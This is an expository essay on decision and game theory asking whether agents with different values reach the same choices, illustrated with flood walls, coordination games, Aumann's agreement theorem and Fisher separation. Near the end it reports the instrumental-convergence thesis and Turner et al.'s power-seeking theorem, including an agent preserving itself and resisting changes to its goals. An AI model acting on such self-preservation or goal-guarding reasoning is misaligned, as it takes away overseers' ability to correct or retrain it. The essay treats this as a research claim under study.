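# Do optimising agents with different values reach the same decisions, and is it useful that their values differ?

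## Values, beliefs and what it means to make the same decision

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. Game theory extends this to several agents whose choices affect one another. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, though theorists apply the same mathematics to firms, governments and computer programs. Both fields bear on whether agents with different values will do the same thing when each does what is best by its own values. Often they will, but this depends on their beliefs and options as much as on their values, so it helps to consider the three separately.

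### The parts of an optimising agent

An optimising agent has options, which are the actions it can take. It has beliefs, in the form of a probability for each way the world might turn out (each "state"). And it has a utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is by the agent's own values. The agent scores an action by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability, and then takes the action with the highest score:

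$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of what happens if it does $a$ and $s$ is the true state. The score is the action's expected utility, essentially as Leonard Savage defined it in 1954 and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out. Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when an agent's choice is evidence about the state, but the rival formulas give the same score when states and actions are independent, as in the example below.

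A utility function records whatever an agent prefers, so utility is not the same as money or selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers giving to charity over buying lavish dinners. The agent's final values, the things it wants for their own sake, are represented by the utilities of outcomes. Actions have only instrumental value, which depends on what they are likely to bring about.

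Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change its decisions. If $u' = ku + c$ with $k$ positive, then $EU'(a) = k\,EU(a) + c$ for every action $a$, because the probabilities sum to one. The actions therefore keep the same order. This is like converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. We can always set an agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 100, and then measure only where the other outcomes fall in between.

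John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four conditions. The agent can compare any two options. Its preferences contain no cycles. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. And when two lotteries share a component, the agent ignores it when comparing them. People break the last condition fairly reliably in experiments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Expected utility theory is still the prevailing theory of how to fit means to ends, but an optimising agent is best understood as an idealisation that some people approach some of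 the time.

### The flood wall

Suppose a household beside a river must decide whether to build a flood wall. Not building is worth 100 if the year is dry and 0 if the river floods. Building costs money and spoils the view, but it keeps the house dry either way, so it is worth some number $b$ whatever the river does. Let $p$ be the probability the household gives to a flood. Not building then has expected utility $100(1-p)$, and building has expected utility $b$. The household builds when

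$$p > 1 - \frac{b}{100}$$

and if the two sides are exactly equal, both choices are optimal. The number $b$ has a definite meaning. A household with $b = 80$ would be just as content with the wall as with a lottery that gave it an 80% chance of a dry year without the wall and a 20% chance of the flood. A low $b$ can come from hating the wall or from shrugging off floods, and for this decision the difference is irrelevant.

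| Household | Builds when $p$ exceeds | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 80$ | 0.20 | no | builds | builds |
| $b = 75$ | 0.25 | no | builds | builds |
| $b = 60$ | 0.40 | no | no | builds |

At $p = 0.3$, not building is worth 70, so the households with $b = 80$ and $b = 75$ build and the one with $b = 60$ does not. They all hold the same belief, so they disagree because their values differ. If two households both have $b = 80$, but one believes $p = 0.3$ and the other $p = 0.1$, the first builds and the second does not, because for the second not building is worth 90. These two disagree only because their beliefs differ. At $p = 0.5$ all three households in the table build, although their values all differ.

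An observer who sees only that a household has no wall cannot tell whether, for example, it has $b = 60$ and $p = 0.3$ or $b = 80$ and $p = 0.1$. Savage's answer was to look at more choices. If the household can choose between a prize if the river floods and the same prize if a coin lands heads, its choice shows which event it thinks is more likely. With a rich enough set of such choices, and preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms, the observer can work out unique probabilities and utilities (the utilities up to rescaling). The method assumes that the prize is worth as much to the household whether or not the river floods, which is doubtful if a flood would damage its home.

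Forecasters know the flood-wall rule as the cost-loss model. Protection costs $C$, an unprotected event costs $L$, and a user should protect when the probability of the event exceeds $C/L$. For the household, the wall costs $100 - b$ and the flood costs 100, which gives $1 - b/100$ again. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a medium-range weather forecasting system, reports the value of its forecasts over a range of cost-loss ratios because the ratio can vary a good deal from user to user. Users with different ratios can rightly respond to the same 30% forecast in different ways, one by protecting and another by doing nothing.

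The same model shows how much of this disagreement depends on ignorance. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses it to value predictions of ice on roads. Write $\alpha$ for $C/L$ and $s$ for the frequency of ice, and count costs in units of $L$. Without a forecast, users with $\alpha$ below $s$ always protect and users with $\alpha$ above $s$ never do, so each pays the smaller of $\alpha$ and $s$. With a perfect forecast the cost is $s\alpha$, because users protect only when there is ice. Users who acted differently without a forecast now act identically, though their values have not changed. Likewise, at $p = 0$ no household with $b$ below 100 builds, and at $p = 1$ every household with $b$ above 0 does. The forecast produces agreement only because they all rank the three outcomes in the same order. A household that preferred being flooded to having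 a wall would not build, whatever the forecast.

Agents with the same values can also decide differently because their options differ. Daniel Bernoulli noted in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not. The two men could have the same utility function for total wealth, but they start with different amounts, so the ticket leads them to different outcomes.

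Whether agents with different values make the same decision also depends on how finely the options are divided. Households at 80 and 75 agree when the choice is wall or no wall. If they could choose any height, they would probably want slightly different walls, which some people would call a disagreement. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956), written after the flood of February 1953 killed over 1,800 people, treats the height of Dutch dikes as an economic choice of this second kind. (A later study from the Dutch planning bureau CPB, *Optimal safety standards dike ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution incomplete and wrong, arguing that the quantity to track is the expected yearly loss from flooding.)

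### Agreeing on the act, the ranking or the means

"They made the same decision" can mean several things, and arguments about whether values matter often slide between them.

The weakest form of agreement is agreement on the act, where the agents take the same action. Agreement on the ranking means that they put all the options in the same order. Suppose two households can also move to higher ground, and $p = 0.5$. The first household scores the wall at 80, staying unprotected at 50 and moving at 20. The second scores the wall at 75, moving at 65 and staying unprotected at 50. Both choose to build the wall, but if the council forbids it, the first stays unprotected and the second moves. If they had agreed on the whole ranking, they would still agree whichever options the council removed.

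Agents who rank their options alike can come to disagree when their beliefs change, even if they still share the same beliefs. At $p = 0.3$ the households at 80 and 75 both prefer building to not building. If both come to believe that $p$ is 0.22, not building is worth 78, and only the household at 80 still prefers to build. Agents who rank outcomes alike can also choose differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. One agent assigns a utility of 10 to walking dry and unencumbered, 5 to carrying the umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Another assigns 8, 4 and 2. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, but the first agent prefers to take the umbrella (5 against 4) and the second prefers to leave it (4.4 against 4). On the flood-wall scale, carrying the umbrella is worth 50 to the first agent and about 33 to the second, so the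 first takes it when the chance of rain exceeds 50% and the second only when it exceeds 67%. Two agents will rank every gamble alike, at every probability, only if their utility functions are rescalings of each other.

Agents can also agree only on the means. One household wants its house to stand so that it can raise children there, and its neighbour wants its own house to stand so that it can sell it. Both build walls and value them instrumentally, but their final values differ, so they will act differently once the houses are safe. Wanting the same means can also make agents rivals, as when the quarry has only enough stone for one wall.

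These comparisons do not show which household cares more. Each number is a position on one household's private scale, so a household at 80 does not want the wall more, in any absolute sense, than a household at 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people may have matching preferences even though one person's scale runs from living hell to a dream come true and the other's from bad to quite bad.

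### Values that mention their holder

Two agents whose values have the same description can still want different outcomes if those values refer to the agent itself, as in "I get the money". *Two agents can have the same source code* (Skalse, 2018), a short post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two copies of one computer program. Skalse takes a utility function to be a function from states of the world to numbers, and counts an agent as optimising it when the agent pushes the world towards states with higher numbers. If both copies have the goal "gain resources" and share an environment, the first pushes towards $(10, 0)$ and the second towards $(0, 10)$, where $(x, y)$ is the state in which the first copy holds $x$ and the second holds $y$. Their utility functions are $x$ and $y$, although their code is identical. Robert Miles, in a comment on the post, attributed the effect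 to the word "I", because an instruction to maximise the resources I control assigns no numbers to states of the world until someone specifies which agent "I" is.

The commenter cousin_it objected that very capable copies would not stay rivals. Before it has observed anything, a copy cannot tell which copy it is. It would therefore rewrite itself to maximise a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, weighting each by the probability it assigns, before any evidence, to being that copy. With two copies and even odds, the sum is $(x+y)/2$, and both copies now prefer $(6, 6)$, which scores 6, to $(10, 0)$, which scores 5. Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have reason to cooperate when conflict would leave them worse off than enforcing cooperation, so the argument is not specific to copies. Chris van Merwijk added that a copy might not know about the others,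 or might be unable to change its own code before it has observed anything. The objection seems to offer the copies a way out of their rivalry, but it grants that they began with different utility functions.

In the strict sense, two people share a value if they both want the river's salmon to survive, but not if they each want to be rich.

### When agents choose in the light of one another

Unlike the river, which floods or stays low whatever the households expect, other agents respond to expectations. In a coordination game, each agent does best by matching or fitting the others' choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people, A and B, who want to meet for dinner. A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's, but each would rather meet at the other's favourite than eat alone. Each cell lists A's utility first.

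| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Both going to Luigi's is an equilibrium because, although B would rather be at Fabio's with A, going there alone would reduce B's utility from 1 to 0. Both going to Fabio's is also an equilibrium. Each diner still maximises expected utility, but the uncertainty is now about the other's choice instead of the weather. If A thinks B will go to Luigi's with probability $q$, then A's expected utility is $2q$ at Luigi's and $1-q$ at Fabio's, so A picks Luigi's when $q$ exceeds 1/3. B picks Luigi's only if B thinks A is more than 2/3 likely to be there. If they cannot confer and each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either restaurant, both optimise correctly,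 but A goes to Luigi's, B goes to Fabio's, and they dine alone.

The diners could still fail to meet even if they had identical values. Suppose both are indifferent between the restaurants, so that meeting at either is worth 1 to each of them. Their shared utility function gives them no reason to choose one restaurant over the other, so they have to rely on an expectation about where the other will go. That expectation typically comes from a convention that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

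A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Going from separate dinners to a meeting at either restaurant is a Pareto improvement, but going from Luigi's to Fabio's is not, because A's payoff drops from 2 to 1. The dinner game also has an equilibrium in which each diner randomises separately, with A choosing Luigi's two times in three and B one time in three. They then meet only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. If they instead watch a single coin and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, they always meet, each has an expected payoff of 3/2, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. This is a Pareto improvement on separate randomising, and it doesn't require either diner's tastes to change. It also doesn't require comparing one diner's utility with the other's, since each diner is better off on his or her own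 scale.

Coordination sometimes requires agents to do different things. When a phone call drops, one person has to ring back and the other has to wait, even if they want exactly the same conversation. Differences in what agents do (behavioural diversity) therefore do not prove that their final values differ (value diversity). Similarly, neighbours who build identical flood walls may want different things. Three questions remain. Why do people disagree, when either beliefs or values could explain the same choice? Does a fixed set of values always give one answer? How does value diversity affect a group whose members have to act together?

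## The view that people disagree because they know different things

Perhaps people disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence. Suppose a householder thinks the river has a 10% chance of flooding this year, and her neighbour, whom she considers honest and sensible, puts it at 50%. He may have walked past the upstream dam last week. She doesn't need to know what he saw, because his estimate already reflects it, so she can treat the estimate as evidence, like a thermometer reading. Her 10% is evidence for him too. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make this argument in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, a paper that Econlib quotes. They hold that someone's opinion tells you enough about what that person knows to remove any disagreement that comes from differing information. If the neighbours still disagree after hearing each other out, then on this view at least one of them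 is not treating the other's opinion as evidence.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) turned this idea into a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree*. He considered two agents who update by Bayes's rule from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any evidence. He proved that if the probabilities they end up with for some event (their posteriors) are common knowledge, the two posteriors must be equal, even if the agents base them on quite different evidence.

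The model lists every state the world might be in. For each agent, it sorts the states into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the states within a group. When a state occurs, the agent learns only which group it belongs to. The agent's posterior probability for an event $E$ is then the fraction of that group's prior probability that lies inside $E$.

To find what is common knowledge, we start with the group that A has learned contains the true state. We add every group of B's that overlaps it, then every group of A's that overlaps the enlarged set, and continue until there is nothing left to add. The resulting set, $C$, contains every state that A thinks possible, or thinks B might think possible, or thinks B might think A might think possible, and so on. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state in $C$.

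The proof takes a few lines. Suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior is $q_A$ and B's is $q_B$. Then A's posterior is $q_A$ in every one of A's groups $G$ inside $C$, so $P(E \cap G) = q_A P(G)$ for each of them. These groups fill $C$ exactly, and adding them up gives

$$P(E \cap C) = q_A\,P(C)$$

B's groups also fill $C$ exactly, so the same sum gives $P(E \cap C) = q_B\,P(C)$. Both posteriors therefore equal $P(E \cap C)/P(C)$. If the agents had different priors, A's and B's equations would use different probability functions, and the last step would fail. If the posteriors were not common knowledge, they could vary from group to group within $C$, and the sums would not simplify.

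### A conversation with nine states

People rarely begin with common knowledge of each other's opinions, so to apply the theorem we must explain how they could get it. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis restate a result they proved in 1982. Two agents share a prior over finitely many states and take turns announcing their probabilities. After each announcement, the listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else. They always reach agreement after finitely many turns.

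In one example, there are nine equally likely states, the true state is 1, and A and B each judge the probability of the event $\{3, 4\}$. A can tell only which of the groups $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5,6\}$ and $\{7,8,9\}$ contains the true state, and B can tell only which of $\{1,2,3,4\}$, $\{5,6,7,8\}$ and $\{9\}$ does. A therefore knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and gives the event a probability of 1/3. B knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and gives the event a probability of 1/2.

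| Announcement | States it publicly rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| B: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Each agent can work out the other's opinion before anyone speaks, because B would give the event probability 1/2 in every state that A considers possible, and A would give it 1/3 in every state that B considers possible. Each knows that their opinions differ, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the opinions are not yet common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 4. In state 4, A could not rule out states 5 or 6, where B would give the event probability 0. So B doesn't know that A knows B's opinion.

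A's first announcement rules out 7, 8 and 9, where A would have said 0. B's reply rules out 5 and 6, where B would have said 0. Neither announcement rules out a state that the listener still thought possible, so neither agent changes its probability. But if the state had been 4, A would have started with $\{4,5,6\}$ as the possible states, B's reply would have left only 4, and A would have said 1. When A repeats 1/3 instead, B learns that the state is not 4 and changes its probability to 1/3.

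If the agents had been haggling, they might have met halfway, at 5/12. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, stresses this difference from haggling with an example in which two agents start in agreement and still change their estimates. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and each agent sees one flip chosen at random, without knowing which the other saw. If both see heads, each is 90% confident that the coin favours heads. Once one of them says so, the confidence of both rises to about 94%, because the other may have seen a different flip.

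Agents can agree without having pooled what they know. In another of the review's examples, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider whether their results match. Whatever they rolled, each gives a match a probability of 1/6, and both know this, so announcing their probabilities teaches them nothing. If Alice instead said "I rolled a 6", Bob would know whether the results matched. Such cases are rare, according to the review, because if the dice were slightly loaded, Alice's probability would reveal her roll.

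A rational conversation can also look irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite sequence of announced probabilities could come from two Bayesians with a common prior, provided that when one claims certainty, the other immediately agrees. Two such agents can both say 1/4 for several turns and then both jump to 3/4. Listening to people argue therefore provides little evidence for or against the view, since almost any transcript is consistent with it, and one that ends without agreement might have stopped too soon.

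### How much talk agreement takes

A conversation could be finite and still outlast the people having it. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), began with the conjecture that this explains why honest, rational people disagree, and ended up proving something close to the opposite. Alice and Bob share a prior and take turns to announce their expectations of some quantity between 0 and 1. They come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$ by their own prior, after at most

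$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, for instance, they need at most 64. The bound does not depend on how much either of them knows.

The proof tracks the square of each agent's expectation, averaged over the prior. When Alice tells Bob her expectation, he has everything he can learn from it as well as his own evidence. From Alice's point of view, that evidence could move him either way, so his new expectation averages out to hers. His mean square therefore exceeds hers by the mean squared gap between their expectations. While they are more than $\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $\delta$, the mean squared gap is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each message raises the mean square by at least that amount. Since the mean square can't exceed 1, there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such messages.

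Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. Aaronson points out that, by the same reasoning, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Most people plainly don't expect this when they enter an argument.

The bound counts only messages, and agents who need few of them may still need a great deal of computation to work out what to conclude. Aaronson also gives a procedure by which agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal Bayesians, but its running time is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is already about 262,000 at $\varepsilon = \delta = 1/4$. He accepts that the procedure is not practical.

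Later papers have changed the assumptions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) covers beliefs about many quantities at once. If the agents report only the actions they would take, they agree to within $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, however many quantities there are.

However, Aaronson's conversation ends as soon as the agents are close, and he notes that one more message might drive them apart again. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs a case in which each agent observes a number from 1 to $k$, and the first announcements reveal only whether a number is at the edge of the range. The conversation takes as many steps as the distance from the edge to the nearer of the two numbers. If $k$ is 1,024 and both numbers are 500, it takes 500 steps, although either agent could have sent its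 number in ten bits. The paper also finds that agreement becomes less reliable as the information is divided among more agents.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the common prior and allows $N$ agents and several objectives, each with its own tolerance. For one objective with $D$ possible states, the number of messages is at most of order

$$N^2 D + \frac{N^7}{(\delta\varepsilon)^2}$$

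The first term of the bound covers reaching a common prior, and the second covers reaching agreement from it. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts give over a million states, so without a common prior the guarantee depends heavily on how complicated the subject is. Aaronson's bound, which assumes a common prior, does not depend on this. The agents must also be willing to end up with a common prior.

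### Whether rational agents must share a prior

Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aaronson sets out a regress argument for this claim, though he rejects its conclusion. If two people seem to have different priors, something caused the difference, such as different teachers. Before that influence they had the same prior, so what they have now are posteriors. Cowen and Hanson trace this back to conception, when only genes differ. It is then hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that other genes would have reversed.

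Hanson (2006) formalised the argument by asking what an agent should think about the process that assigned everyone's priors. If that process is unrelated to which events are likely, an agent who received an optimistic prior can't treat that as evidence that things will go well. Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

Aumann supposes that two agents initially consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. One sees a toss land heads and gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. The other sees a toss land tails and gives heads a 1/3 chance. When they announce these numbers, each infers what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Now suppose that both watch the same toss land heads, but the second agent started with the opinion the first would have after seeing nine heads and nine tails. The first agent now says 2/3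 and the second says 11/21, or about 0.52. Neither has private evidence and each knows exactly why the other disagrees, so further talk gives them no reason to move. More shared evidence would still bring them together, and after 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, both would say about 0.70.

Two agents may never have shared a prior, however far back we go, but the regress assumes that they did. It is tempting because the second agent's prior looks just like forgotten evidence. Aaronson ends his paper by calling the common prior assumption "fundamentally misguided". He says that Sunday school partly sets five-year-olds' priors, rather than giving them evidence with which to update a shared prior over religions. Nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience predicts a common prior either. He replies to Hanson that Alice can calculate what she would expect if she had Bob's prior without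 adopting that expectation. He thinks there may be more than one rational prior, not that every prior is rational.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision maker, so it offers no reason to treat them differently. Aumann argued in 1998 that common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior, but Hanson lists Morris and Faruk Gul among those who do not find his argument compelling.

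People's actual behaviour is evidence against the assumptions taken together, but it's harder to say which one is wrong. *Public Disagreement* (2012) observes that members of different social groups often hold very different beliefs even when everyone knows that they do, which appears to conflict with a common prior. Aumann had already noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. He thought this might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, but not conclusive, because each person might suspect the other of systematic bias. Trade raises a similar difficulty, because earlier theorems, summarised by Morris (1994) in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, show that new information alone will not lead agents with a common prior to trade. An offer to bet reveals something about what the bettor knows, and the other side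 should take that into account.

Beliefs are still constrained without a common prior, as *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues. The two coin-watchers, for example, must each still update correctly on every toss. The theorem seems to establish that unshared information alone cannot make two ideal agents keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge, but it does not establish that unshared information is what divides actual people.

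### What remains when the probabilities agree

Even if we grant the common prior, the theorem equalises only probabilities, not utilities. Households with $b = 80$ and $b = 60$ can talk until both put the chance of a flood at 0.3, and the first will still build a wall while the second won't. They can also apply the theorem to each other's values and agree that the wall is worth 80 to the first household and 60 to the second. They would then agree on the facts about the river and each other, but still act differently. Taylor, in *Agreeing to disagree politically*, accepts that perfectly rational people can differ in their values and preferences. Taylor argues that disagreements over policy are nonetheless unreasonable, but needs an extra premise from John Rawls's political liberalism, according to which citizens should set their moral differences aside when they settle society's basic rules.

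### Explaining behaviour without differences in taste

The view that people differ only in information and circumstances also needs an account of values. Stigler and Becker (1977) supply one in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposing that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and that economists should look for differences in prices and incomes to explain every difference in behaviour.

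They use "price" to mean much more than the figure on a label. In their theory, a household values market goods only as inputs, which it combines with time and skill to produce what it ultimately wants, such as the enjoyment of music. The "shadow price" of that enjoyment is what the household must use up to produce one more unit of it, and this depends on the household's experience. Two households with the same ultimate values can buy different things in the same market because their shadow prices differ.

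Music shows how experience can imitate a change of taste. The shadow price of music appreciation is

$$\pi = \frac{w}{MP} - A$$

where $w$ is the value of an hour, $MP$ is the extra appreciation that another hour of listening produces, and $A$ is the value of the future time saved because listening now builds skill. If practice doubles what an hour yields, the first term halves. The practised listener consumes more music appreciation because it has become cheaper, and the utility function has stayed the same.

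With heroin, by contrast, past use makes euphoria more expensive to produce, so the user consumes less euphoria but may take more heroin. If the dose needed for a given amount of euphoria doubles and the user cuts euphoria by a quarter, heroin use rises by half. Stigler and Becker derive the testable claim that demand for a harmfully addictive good should respond little to price if its use rises with exposure, whereas demand for a good like music, where exposure builds skill, should respond strongly.

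They treat habit as a way to save on the cost of deciding. Suppose a full search for the best price costs $C$, the good costs about $p$, and the result of a search goes out of date at a rate $d$ per purchase. The cheapest policy is to search once every

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{d\,p}}$$

purchases. If a search costs as much as two units of the good and $d$ is 1%, the shopper should buy from the same place 20 times before looking again. Someone whose search costs a quarter as much should look every 10 purchases. An observer might call the first shopper loyal and the second restless, but they could have identical tastes. Similarly, old people may adapt less than young people to a permanent change because they have fewer years in which new skills can repay the effort.

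Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. This is a reasonable test for a research programme, and "tastes differ" is often a lazy explanation. But nobody observes a person's stock of musical skill or "euphoric capital", so if two people with the same income, prices and history still behave differently, a defender can always suggest some unmeasured skill. Testing the predictions about price helps, but those predictions come from particular models of addiction and could be correct even if people's final values differ. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls tastes both intractable and indispensable, because preferences and expectations together determine what people choose. Stigler and Becker also need tastes, since their households must have a utility function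 before prices can affect them, but they assume that everyone has the same one.

Even that would not give everyone the same values in the strict sense, because two households with the same tastes may each want the last loaf in the shop for themselves.

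## The view that different goals recommend the same means

Agents can want different things and still make the same choice when one option is best for all of them. If two builders offer the same flood wall and one charges less, households that disagree about whether to build still agree about which builder to hire. Economists and philosophers have identified several conditions that guarantee such agreement. Some think agents with almost any goal would agree in this way, at least about money, survival and power.

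### Dominance and better odds

One action dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. An agent whose choice has no effect on the state can pick the dominant action without knowing any probabilities. Two agents who rank the outcomes in the same order will agree on that action, even if they disagree about how much better one outcome is than another and how likely each state is.

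Most real options are better in some states and worse in others. First-order stochastic dominance avoids this problem by comparing the chances of reaching each level of success. Lottery A dominates lottery B in this sense if, for every amount of money, A gives at least as high a chance of receiving that amount or more, and a higher chance for at least one amount.

| | Pays 0 | Pays 50 | Pays 100 | At least 50 | At least 100 |
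|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| **B** | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 30% |

We can write the expected utility of either lottery as

$$u(0) + P(\text{at least }50)\,[u(50)-u(0)] + P(\text{at least }100)\,[u(100)-u(50)]$$

Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, and A multiplies each by a larger probability. Cautious and reckless gamblers therefore both choose A, although B may turn out to pay more. The condition is also necessary for all such gamblers to choose A, because if B gave a better chance of reaching some amount, an agent who cared about almost nothing except reaching that amount would choose B.

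In the umbrella example, neither choice dominates. Carrying the umbrella gives a better chance of at least the middle outcome (100% against 40%), but leaving it behind gives a better chance of the best outcome (40% against 0%). Two agents who ranked the outcomes the same way could therefore still choose differently.

### Better information

Dominance requires agents to rank outcomes alike, but agents with opposite rankings can still agree about which source of information to use. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that every expected-utility maximiser, whatever its values, prior and options, does at least as well with source A as with source B if and only if B is a degraded copy of A. B is a degraded copy if we could produce its messages by randomly altering A's, without looking again at the state of the world.

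Suppose a river gauge gives a warning in 90% of flood years and 10% of dry years. A neighbour passes its message on, but at random gets it wrong one time in four. The neighbour then gives a warning in 70% of flood years and 30% of dry years. With a 30% prior chance of a flood, the households get these expected utilities:

| Household | No information | Neighbour | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 80$ | 80 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
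| $b = 60$ | 70 | 74.2 | 83.4 |
| $b = 40$ | 70 | 70 | 76.6 |

As before, the numbers are comparable only within a row. The household with $b = 40$ gains nothing from the neighbour, because the chance of a flood is only 50% even after a warning, and it builds only if the chance is above 60%. Every household prefers the gauge, and so does a rice farmer who hopes the river will flood and wants to know whether to plant.

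Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Anyone with the gauge can imitate the neighbour by reversing a quarter of the gauge's messages at random, so the gauge can't be worse. It is harder to prove that whenever neither source is a degraded copy of the other, some agents do better with one and some with the other. Suppose one siren sounds in every flood year but also in 40% of dry years, and another sounds in 60% of flood years and in no dry years. The household with $b = 80$ prefers the first siren (88.4 against 84.4), while the household with $b = 40$ prefers the second (77.2 against 70).

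The theorem also assumes that both sources cost the same. This matters because agents with different values can agree that one means is better but disagree about how much better it is. If the neighbour's word is free but renting the gauge lowers each household's payoff by 8 points on its own scale, only the household with $b = 60$ rents it.

### Patience and the loan market

Irving Fisher showed in 1930 that a market for loans can lead patient and impatient people to choose the same investment. Suppose a firm can pay its owner either 100 now or 120 in a year. Without a loan market, an impatient owner who counts each unit paid next year as 0.7 units today values the later payment at 84, so takes the 100. A patient owner who counts each unit as 0.9 values the later payment at 108, so waits.

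Now suppose both can borrow and lend at 10%. The later payment is worth

$$\frac{120}{1.10} = 109.09$$

in today's money, so both owners choose it. The impatient one borrows 109.09, spends it at once and repays the loan with the 120. The patient one simply waits. An owner who wants to spend in both years can borrow 54.55 now and have 60 left next year, whereas taking the 100 and lending half would give only 50 now and 55 next year. For any spending plan that the 100 can fund, the 120 can fund a better one. The owners' patience still affects when they spend, but it no longer affects what the firm should do. At an interest rate of 25% the later payment is worth only 96 now, and both owners take the 100.

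The result, known as Fisher's separation theorem, requires that the owners can borrow at close to the rate at which they can lend. If they can lend at 10% but must pay 30% to borrow, the impatient owner can raise only 92.31 against the later payment of 120 and so takes the 100 instead, while the patient one still waits. The owners must also care only about the money. If the firm has to fell a wood to earn the 120, and one owner loves the wood, borrowing cannot replace what that owner loses.

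### Resources, survival and keeping one's goals

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the claim now known as instrumental convergence. They were writing about advanced AI and did not assume that intelligent systems would share human goals. Bostrom claimed that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

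The reasoning resembles Fisher's, with other all-purpose means in place of money. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the familiar example that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The same is true of nearly any other errand. Similarly, if an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible comes to want as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, and an agent with almost any other goal has a similar reason to keep its own.

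These examples are persuasive, but they don't show how many goals are exceptions or how strongly the rest favour the same action. We need a way to count goals to find out.

### The road to the hub

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a theorem supporting this view in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent comes to a fork where one road leads only to destination A and the other leads to a hub, from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. The agent will stay forever at the destination it reaches, and it cares only about which destination that is.

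If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we might draw the values of the four destinations independently from one continuous distribution. Each destination is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four lie beyond the hub, so the hub road is best with probability 3/4. Yet the agents who take it scatter afterwards, and a quarter of all agents end up at each destination. Two agents drawn at random choose the same road with probability

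$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

but the same destination with probability only 1/4. If the hub led to 99 destinations instead of three, they would choose the same road about 98% of the time and the same destination 1% of the time. Agreement on the means can therefore grow as agreement on the end shrinks.

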